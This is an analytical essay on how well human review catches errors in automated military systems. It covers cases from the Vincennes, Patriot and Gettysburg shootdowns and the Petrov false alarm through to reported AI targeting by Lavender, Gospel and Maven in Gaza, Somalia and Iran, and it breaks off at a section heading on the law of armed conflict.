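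Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe is right that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked, but an airliner that has just taken off has hardly any reason to dive towards a warship, so a real descent would have been strong evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner. Rogers had also planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signal from the aircraft, which suggests that new evidence could still change his decision.

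The U.S. Department of Defense report found that Rogers acted prudently on the information he received. It also concluded that a captain who had relied only on the computer's data might not have fired. The check failed mainly because nobody with the authority to stop the launch looked at the altitude, though time was also short.

### Patriot in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the errors came from the software of the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. Its job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, not to provide general air defence, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The software classified one allied aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and another as a ballistic missile, and Patriot batteries shot both down. One was British and the other American, according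 to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, and three crew members died. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

A separate estimate of intent could not have corrected these classifications. Once the software had identified an aircraft as a missile flying at a radar, there was no reason to ask what its pilot meant to do, because such a missile has no innocent purpose.

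The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to deliberate, and Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

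Two of the 11 engagements that the panel describes, or 18 percent, were mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie was much lower, about one in 20,000, because friendly aircraft flew so many sorties (41,000).

The operators also had little information to help them catch an error. The military IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links to other radars and command posts were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". SpaceNews reported that the panel had concluded Patriot had too much autonomy. The panel did recommend more operator control, but this would help only if operators also had information to check the system against. An operator who knew that friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles by thousands to one would have had good reason to hesitate, even without a working IFF system. The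 panel also proposed repairing IFF and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. An aircraft's position in a corridor is evidence that it is friendly, and this evidence doesn't depend on the IFF reply.

### The Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, fired at two friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet survived by ejecting before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

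The Navy's investigation found that the ship's IFF had repeated faults, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed both systems were working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their displays as "unknown". Yemen's Houthi forces had just fired drones and missiles at the carrier group, and the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

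The usual means of correcting such a mistake were also impaired. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

A fault in the ship's own IFF can make an aircraft's failure to reply uninformative, just as the broken set did in the earlier example. The Gettysburg's watch team could not allow for this because nobody had told them the IFF was faulty.

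Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the Gettysburg's crew members for relying too much on the ship's technology and for failing to voice concerns. They put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they judged wrong given all the information available. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the group. It had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

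Several other people had the authority to intervene. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigation also found that the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose. That may have been hard to do, since the two launches came about a minute apart.

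The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other Aegis ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Crews on different ships might each have thought they could rely on a well-tested system, when their ships all had the same fault.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A nuclear warning system has to detect missiles and assess whether they are part of a deliberate attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and an airborne command post took off.

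The apparent attack came from software that simulated one for testing, and no sensor had detected a missile. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* and related documents describe a less clear cause than the popular explanation that a technician loaded the wrong tape. The simulation somehow passed from a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

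Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980, which UPI (2019) attributes partly to a failed computer chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that looked like attack warnings, but with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, expected that changing the format of these test messages and improving error checks would prevent a repeat.

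Officers could catch both kinds of error because the errors arose after the sensors had collected their data. A U.S. Senate report lists several separate sources of warning, including radars that detect submarine-launched missiles and ground stations that process data. A simulated attack on NORAD's screens could not make a distant radar detect anything. In 1979, it took about six minutes to establish that satellite data did not support the alarm. The people who checked therefore had independent evidence, which the Gettysburg's crew lacked.

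Time describes a memo to Carter in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown concluded that the automated parts of the system might mislead from time to time, but that there was no chance anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data. The four false alarms support his first claim better than his second. People caught all four, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the chance of failure is zero. If people missed one such alarm in ten, they would still catch four in a row about 66 percent of the time.

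### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched missiles. After about five minutes, the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, as RFE/RL explains.

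Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the warning as false. The system reported only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. The system was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars had not detected anything, although this was weak evidence at first because they could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon. But he also insisted that he had acted more on gut feeling than logic, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). He thought that the people on the other side of the ocean probably didn't want war.

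Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' rule quite well. His belief that Americans did not want war was an estimate of the base rate, and the small number of missiles was evidence whose strength can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that one real first strike in 100 would begin with only five missiles, but half of all satellite faults would show so few. A fault would then be 50 times as likely as a real strike to produce a warning of five missiles. These figures are invented, but Petrov had no more reliable ones to work from.

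If Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, radar would have detected it a few minutes later, leaving Soviet leaders less time to respond, whereas a false confirmation might have led them to launch missiles that nobody could call back. It is uncertain that they would have launched. The Wikipedia article *Stanislav Petrov* cites a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that retaliation requires confirmation from several sources. Petrov was probably an important safeguard, though perhaps not the only one.

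He also had to use authority that his superiors might not have wanted him to use. They praised him at first, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. An officer who saw this happen to a colleague might be less willing to dismiss the next alarm.

### RYaN

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, tried to detect an attack while Western leaders were still planning it, before there were any missiles in flight for Petrov's satellites to detect. In 1981, its chairman, Yuri Andropov, announced a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. There was no evidence that NATO intended to strike first, according to the National Security Archive (2018). East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, helped with the work until 1989, according to Stasi documents in the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

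RYaN had two parts. Intelligence officers abroad watched for signs of preparation, such as lights on late at night in government offices, and a computer model combined military, political and economic data. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, which draws on a declassified American report, says the model's database had more than 40,000 weighted elements.

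According to that report, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the program measured the "correlation of forces", the overall strength of the Soviet Union relative to its enemies. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100, and its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above. The program would warn of danger if the Soviet score fell too far.

This is mainly a measure of capability. The model's designers assumed that American leaders would become more likely to attack as the Soviet Union became weaker. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore raise the apparent danger of an American attack, even if nothing had changed in Washington. Benavoli and colleagues' threat score also mixes capability with intent, but it at least includes some observations of what the aircraft is doing.

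The observations that RYaN's officers collected could be misleading for a different reason. Suppose they watch for 100 signs. Each appears in 10 percent of ordinary months and in 20 percent of months when someone is preparing an attack, and the signs are independent. In a typical ordinary month, 10 signs appear and 90 do not:

| What headquarters receives | Calculation | Effect on the odds of an attack |
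|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 signs that appeared | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 times higher |
| All 100 results | 2¹⁰ × (0.8/0.9)⁹⁰ | About 39 times lower |

If officers report only the signs they find, a typical peaceful month thus looks like strong evidence of war preparations. Asking them to watch for more signs makes the problem worse, because more will turn up by chance. The signs are also unlikely to be independent. A budget crisis could keep lights on late in several ministries at once, and a routine exercise could produce a dozen military signs.

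Pressure from headquarters made the reports even less reliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that officers did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Their superiors could then treat them as confirmation of their own fears. Such reports would change mainly when Moscow became more worried, whereas an honest count of lit windows would at least have reflected changes in behaviour in London.

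RYaN's effect on Soviet decisions is less clear. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* describes a dispute over whether Soviet leaders feared war in this period. In 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded that the leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board later argued that the evidence did not justify such certainty and that some of the leaders probably did fear war. Even if they did, their fear came before RYaN's reports, since Andropov had announced the search for signs of an attack before the officers had anything to report.

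### Petrov and the Vincennes compared

People often cite Petrov as proof that human judgement can catch a machine's mistakes. The Vincennes is at least as good an example of human judgement introducing a mistake, since the computer had the right altitude and the crew replaced it with a wrong one.

| Case | What the machine showed | What people believed | Time available | What decided the outcome |
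|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | An approaching Iraqi jet | It would fly past | Several minutes | Crew recognised the attack too late |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A diving F-14 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Nobody in command checked the altitude |
| Patriot, 2003 | Incoming missiles | The same | No figure in the panel's summary | Operators trusted the software and had little to check it against |
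| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft with no valid IFF reply | Cruise missiles | About a minute between shots | Crew did not know that the IFF was faulty |
| NORAD, 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Possibly an attack | About 6 minutes | Other sensors detected nothing |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles | A malfunction | About 5 minutes | Petrov doubted the system |

Petrov and the Vincennes's crew reasoned in rather similar ways, giving great weight to what they already believed. Petrov did not expect an attack and discounted a machine that reported one, while the crew expected an attack and discounted data that pointed to an airliner. Petrov's belief happened to be right, but the Stark's crew also expected no attack and were wrong.

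Trusting machines over people might have saved Flight 655, but it would have been disastrous during NORAD's false warning of 1979. The opposite policy would have saved the allied aircraft in Iraq only if the operators had started with the right expectation. The cases better support checking against separate evidence, as NORAD's staff did. On the Vincennes, even a glance at the console would have provided such evidence, because the false altitude came from a person.

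The cases also support delay when waiting adds little risk. Petrov could safely wait for the radars, while Rogers believed that waiting might lose the ship. The Vincennes's missiles and the approaching aircraft's presumed weapons both had limited ranges, so Rogers could not put off the decision for long. Better data would have helped him more than a general instruction to be cautious.

### Why inquiries give no error rates

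Six famous cases can't show how often people catch errors, because they aren't a random sample. Navies hold long inquiries when a ship is hit or an airliner is shot down, but if a crew briefly mistakes an airliner for a fighter and then corrects the mistake, there is usually nothing to investigate.

Accident inquiries alone cannot show how often human review catches errors. In a hypothetical case, one navy's crews wrongly suspect 1,000 airliners and correct themselves 990 times, while another's wrongly suspect 10 and never correct themselves. Each navy shoots down 10 airliners and holds 10 inquiries, all of which find that human review failed, although review caught 99 percent of the errors in the first navy and none in the second.

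The Vincennes report includes some of the missing background. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. But a challenge is not necessarily an error, and the report does not give the number of times a crew misidentified an aircraft and then realised the mistake.

Petrov's case has the opposite selection bias, because he became famous for being right. WGBH notes that his story reached the West only through a Soviet general's memoirs, published in the 1990s. Other officers may have dismissed false alarms without anyone writing about it, or passed them on to superiors who dismissed them. No early-warning officer has had to judge a warning of a real nuclear attack, so there is no record of how often people like Petrov would wrongly dismiss one.

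Inquiries are much better at explaining how an error happened than at measuring how often review works. The tapes from the Vincennes let investigators follow the airliner second by second and reconstruct which buttons many of the operators pressed. To measure how often review works, a navy would need to keep similar records of ordinary watches, including every wrong identification a crew corrected before anyone fired.

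## Reports of wartime use

Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had the ship's own tapes. Armed forces have released few comparable records from Gaza, Somalia or Iran, so most of what the public knows about their software comes from official statements, soldiers' accounts to reporters, and outsiders' inferences from casualty figures. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access, it is hard to establish what part such a system played in a particular strike.

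Each kind of source on wartime use has its own weaknesses. Reporters can compare an official statement with later evidence, but officials choose what to leave out. Named witnesses risk their reputations if their accounts prove false, but those who survived a strike never saw the software. Anonymous witnesses can describe what a military would prefer to hide, but readers can't judge their motives or how much they could have known. Casualty figures can show that more civilians died without showing why.

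### How Lavender reportedly scored people

Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to intelligence officers who used it, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the news site Local Call. It relies on six anonymous officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

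Lavender learned from data on known members and looked for people who resembled them. Its inputs are secret, but a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

War can make such features much less informative. Suppose that in peacetime 60 percent of militants and 10 percent of other people change phones within a few months, a likelihood ratio of 6. If bombing and displacement raise those figures to 90 and 75 percent, the ratio drops to 1.2. A system that still used 6 would overstate the odds that someone is a militant fivefold on this feature alone. These figures are invented, but *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) makes the same point about people in Gaza who borrow a relative's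 phone or keep moving to survive.

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied Lavender from outside, says in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, the program has examples of known members and a much larger group of people of unknown status. Suppose 20 percent of the people with a certain calling pattern are known members. If the army already knows 40 percent of all members, about half the people with that pattern are members (0.2/0.4). If it knows only 25 percent, the figure is 80 percent (0.2/0.25). The scores therefore depend on someone's estimate of how many members remain unknown.

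The calculation also depends on known members resembling the unknown ones. One of the six officers, whom +972 calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the program probably had to find them by their resemblance to more prominent people. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Training on those examples would make the program more likely to mark other people with civilian jobs.

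Everyone who scored above a cut-off was listed as a potential target. Four of the six officers said the list had about 37,000 names at its peak. B. said that they lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. A decision threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a shortage of targets doesn't make it less bad to kill a civil defence worker by mistake.

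### What "90 percent accurate" measured

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

If 10 percent of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, the system made 3,700 mistakes. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. Since 3,700 is less than 0.2 percent of the people in Gaza who were not members, a system with this record would have been right about nearly everyone it scored, but it scored so many people that it would still have made thousands of mistakes.

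The 90 percent figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample. People just above a cut-off are less likely to be members than people far above it, if the scores mean anything. This invented example shows what happens when the cut-off moves:

| Group | People marked | Members | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 19,000 (95%) | 1,000 |
| Next highest | 17,000 | 14,300 (84%) | 2,700 |
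| Both groups | 37,000 | 33,300 (90%) | 3,700 |
| Added on a day short of targets | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) | 2,500 |

An officer working through the last group might believe that nine names in ten were correct when only half were. B. said that a lower threshold did add the names of police officers and civil defence personnel.

The sample also does not show how many of the marked people were fighters. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and one source asked whether someone who had left the organisation or who helped it without pay counted as affiliated. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted some of the program's mistakes as correct.

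### The 20-second check

The best-known figure about Lavender, 20 seconds of review per person, comes from B. alone. B. said that the only check on a junior target was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings, and that hearing the person's voice was enough to tell. Permission to bomb then depended on an assessment of the expected harm to others.

This check had the advantage of using separate evidence, but it could catch only women marked by mistake. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people before the check and half of them were women, removing the women would cut the error rate from 10 to about 5 percent. If nine-tenths were men, the rate would still be about 9 percent. B.'s description fits the second case better, because he said that most errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

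B.'s own figures suggest that the army chose to keep the reviews short. He said he checked dozens of people a day. Fifty checks of 20 seconds take 17 minutes, whereas a ten-hour shift would allow 12 minutes for each. He may have had other duties, but the army could have assigned more people. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in less than three weeks. Another officer told +972 that junior militants were not worth the manpower. A warship's crew cannot add time or analysts in this way when an aircraft is three minutes away.

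More time would have helped only if the reviewers knew what to look for. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, which summarises testimonies in the newspaper Haaretz, quotes an anonymous veteran who said that reservists with no intelligence background joined the Targeting Directorate, the military's centre for producing targets. The veteran said staff there marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. The staff seem to have applied this rule themselves, and it is at least as crude as anything attributed to Lavender.

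### The Israeli military's account

In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says that appearing in it does not make a person eligible for attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm of each strike.

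| Claim about Lavender | Source | Military's response |
|---|---|---|
| It scored almost everyone in Gaza | Anonymous officers | No system predicts who is a terrorist |
| It marked 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | No such kill list exists |
| About 10 percent were wrong | Anonymous officers, citing an internal check | Gives no error rate |
| Review took 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | Analysts must examine each target independently |
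| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable per junior militant | Two anonymous officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |

Some of these accounts are compatible, because the military describes what its directives require, the officers describe what they say they did, and soldiers don't always follow directives. But if the officers are right about the scores, the military's denial that it tries to predict membership is false. The denial is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. According to +972, which obtained a recording, the colonel described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants, with officers setting the threshold. The colonel was discussing the May 2021 fighting and did not name Lavender, so the lecture supports the officers' description of the method but not their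 account of how the army used it after October 2023.

The Israeli military told the Washington Post, in a statement that the NZ Herald carried, that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. It has not published figures that would let anyone test this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders also can't fully assess the reports about Lavender unless the military opens its systems to them.

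Schwarz interviewed Israeli reserve officers about these systems and heard of more resistance from analysts than +972's sources described. Analysts distrusted percentages they couldn't explain and abandoned many systems for that reason. Developers found that analysts were more willing to accept a target if the screen showed that a respected colleague, called "Sharon" in the paper, had already looked at it. This may have weakened the review, because an analyst who trusts Sharon has less reason to look closely, and Sharon's approval is not separate evidence if she worked from the same data.

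The paper also cites a case in which officers caught a mistake that could have made targets of about 1,000 teenagers. Software had misread a list of high-school students taking an exam as a list of potential militants. Anyone who read the original document could easily recognise the error, but officers who checked only whether a person was male would have missed it for every boy on the list.

Schwarz mainly argues that a system without errors could have led to similar destruction, because it would still have supplied a separate justification for each of thousands of attacks. If all 37,000 people had been militants, bombing them at home would still have killed their families. Better scores could have spared those wrongly marked as militants and their relatives, but people decided how many civilians the army was willing to kill alongside each militant.

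### Gospel and the number of targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures rather than people. The military has acknowledged this system more openly. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, the military said in June 2024 that the Gospel combines intelligence and points analysts towards objects that may be connected to armed groups. Analysts must then investigate independently and obtain an officer's approval.

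A reserve officer told Schwarz that the Gospel presents analysts with a queue of targets, ordered by probability and importance. Another said that the software requires two independent sources for every target. If so, the requirement is a useful safeguard, because a tired analyst can't waive it. But the same officer said that users could lower the probability threshold for investigating a target, and that in wartime they might look at targets below the usual 80 percent.

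Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day in May 2021. A named former commander is a good source for both figures, but one day in a war is a poor basis for calculating an annual rate, which would be 730 times the earlier one. More targets also become visible in wartime, with or without AI, because fighters move around and use their phones.

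By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). An article from the Barcelona research institute IEMed (2025) cites this number as support for the view that people were not meaningfully in control of every stage. That inference depends on how many people were reviewing targets. The total averages about 320 targets a day, which would have meant 16 a day for each of 20 analysts, or fewer than two each for 200.

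It is also unclear how many of those targets came from software during the war. Schwarz cites the military's announcement on the war's 27th day that it had attacked 12,000 targets and produced 1,200 new ones. If both numbers cover the whole period, the military produced an average of about 44 new targets a day, less than half of Kochavi's figure, and most of the targets it attacked came from lists that existed before the war. Analysts would have had months to check those targets, although a building can change hands in that time.

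### Membership and intent

A Lavender score estimates, at most, whether a person belongs to an organisation, which can be true for years, including while he is asleep. A score of 90 would therefore not mean a 90 percent chance that he was about to attack. If someone is 90 percent likely to be a member, and 1 member in 100 is preparing an attack on any given night, the probability that he is a member preparing an attack that night is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent.

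The Israeli military had little need to estimate intent if it treated membership of an armed group as sufficient grounds for attack. It told The Guardian in a statement that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. According to +972's sources, the army preferred to bomb marked people at home because it could find them most easily there. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house. The two systems marked people and located them, whereas the officer's decision on the warship in the earlier example depends on what the pilot will do in the next three minutes.

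Membership in an armed group is easier to verify than intent, at least in principle. Payrolls, captured documents and informants can establish membership, whereas a pilot may not yet have decided what to do. Analysts checking Lavender's output could therefore have looked for much better evidence than a warship's crew can. If the officers' account is right, the army had raw intelligence on each person and told its staff they did not need to read it.

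An earlier Israeli system came closer to estimating intent. During a wave of attacks in 2015, mostly by teenagers with no link to armed groups, the security service Shin Bet built a model to predict who would attack next. According to Schwarz, the model gave every Palestinian teenager a risk score based on social media posts, location data and other signs, and it led to hundreds of arrests. One sign was a new haircut, because attackers had often got one shortly before their attacks.

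A haircut is weak evidence that a teenager is planning an attack, since teenagers often get haircuts. If 1 teenager in 10,000 was planning an attack, and attackers were three times as likely as others to have had a haircut that week, a haircut would raise the probability to about 3 in 10,000. Many signs together could raise it much further, if they were independent. But an arrest, like shooting down an aircraft, destroys the evidence needed to check the prediction, although the authorities can release someone they arrested by mistake.

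### Maven in Syria and Iraq

The American military used Maven, its object-detection software, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia from December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, cites Katrina Manson's book on the project for this date.

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying three men. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. According to Manson's book, Maven had detected the vehicle after people missed it, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

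A named witness supports the claim of harm, while the claim about Maven is based on Manson's reporting. The US military rejected Barakat's account and never released the results of a second review.

If Manson is right, the detector found a vehicle, as it was designed to do. Deciding that the men inside were a threat required a judgement about their identity and intent, and nothing in Shabibi's account indicates that Maven made that judgement. The commander apparently had to judge a moving vehicle at night, during a raid in which most surveillance was directed at the compound.

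Better detection can therefore increase the number of wrongful attacks even if people's judgement stays the same. Suppose nine harmless vehicles pass near each raid, a crew notices 60 percent of them without software and all of them with it, and the commander mistakes one in ten of the vehicles noticed for a threat. Wrongful attacks rise from 0.54 to 0.9 per raid. The crew would also notice more real attackers, so the software might still be worth having, but only if the commander has some way to tell attackers from harmless vehicles.

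The evidence is stronger for American strikes in Iraq in early 2024. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public declaration about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that an earlier American review had judged two civilian deaths more likely than not.

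In this case, an official has confirmed that Maven was involved and that a civilian died, but these facts do not establish that Maven's output caused the death. The algorithm may have marked the wrong building, or a real military site that al-Rawi happened to be near.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's broader analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept, 2026), compares civilian harm in Somalia with the timing of Maven's arrival. It finds no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the project's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

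The finding is a fair challenge to officials who say that AI makes strikes more precise, since they have the data to demonstrate it. But the timing can't establish that Maven caused the additional deaths, though the headline implies it did, because the Pentagon had already loosened its rules in 2017, before Maven arrived. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, says that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and required less certainty about civilian casualties.

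The number of strikes also grew. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 in President Obama's eight years (6 a year) and 219 in President Trump's first four (about 55 a year). If each strike had remained equally dangerous to civilians, civilian deaths per year would have risen about ninefold.

Two incidents in Somalia, one before Maven arrived there and one after, show how hard it is to separate these causes. On 12 November 2017, before Maven's arrival, a strike killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate farmland, and Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions, according to The Intercept (2019). On 1 April 2018, after Maven's arrival, a drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes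 a military inquiry which found that the strike team had mistaken the woman and child for a man. Some of the team were inexperienced. A before-and-after comparison would count these two deaths in the period after Maven's arrival even if the team never used it.

The number of strikes that Maven supported is still classified, and without it the same totals fit opposite conclusions. Suppose that civilian harm rose from 10 incidents per 100 strikes before Maven to 15 per 100 afterwards. All of these combinations produce that rise:

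| Share of later strikes using Maven | Incidents per 100 strikes without Maven | Incidents per 100 strikes with Maven | Apparent effect of Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 35 | Much more harm |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | None |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Half as much harm |

Even if the military released the share, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven. They could then compare strikes with and without it under the same rules and against similar targets. Without those controls, a difference between the two groups might arise because commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest cases.

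The casualty records are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American action has killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007, in 37 incidents, while the US military has confirmed five deaths. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other countries' strikes can be counted as American. Thirty-seven incidents over almost 19 years is about two a year. If that rate were steady, any given year would have about a 1 in 20 chance of five or more incidents, so a few months with more incidents than usual would prove little even if the rules had not changed.

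### The 2026 campaign against Iran

American forces used Maven in combat on a far larger scale against Iran in 2026. In the interview with Hendrix, Manson said that Central Command had reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. Central Command's commander and spokesperson both said that its AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to as little as seconds. Neither named the tools, but Manson's reporting identifies them as Maven and the language model Claude.

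Manson cautioned that the number of strikes was not necessarily due to AI, and her figures for Maven's capacity support this. American forces struck roughly 300 targets a day over the first five and a half weeks, well below even the 1,000 that Maven could reportedly process before it had language models. Planners also tend to prepare the targets for an opening day long in advance. The number of strikes therefore can't show how quickly anyone reviewed a target, and spare capacity could have been used to review each one more carefully.

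According to GZERO Media, the US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Palantir similarly says that people remain responsible for approving targets. Both statements are consistent with the attack at Barisha, which a commander ordered. Manson, a reporter, concludes from interviews that the speed of the process is eroding people's ability to cross-check. Her story of the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" is about one soldier, and GZERO Media does not say it happened during the Iran campaign.

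Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 also said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their argument was about how approval works, so it would hold even if every strike in Iran had hit a lawful target.

The deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab has become part of this debate, and Military Times wrote in March that it cast a shadow over the Pentagon's AI targeting push. But Maven's use in the campaign does not establish that it proposed the school as a target. A school can be hit because an algorithm misclassified it, an analyst relied on an old map, someone mistyped a coordinate, or a missile aimed at something else went off course. Only the first would be a software error, although software could also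 pass on an old map's mistake to many users.

*Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a claim by Trita Parsi, an analyst at the Quincy Institute, that Israel bombed a place in Tehran called Police Park because AI mistook it for a police building and nobody checked. Parsi offered no witness or document about how Israel chose the target, and a hurried analyst reading a map could make the same mistake. To find out what happened in Tehran or Minab, investigators would need the target's file, showing which person or program first proposed it, what data supported the proposal, and what the officer who approved it had opened before doing so.

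## Law, policy and the dispute over required human judgement

Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, an officer who approves an attack has the same duties whether a colleague or a program proposed the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military software, and added its own observations. In them, the ICRC says that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and can't transfer that responsibility to a program.

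### What an attacker must do

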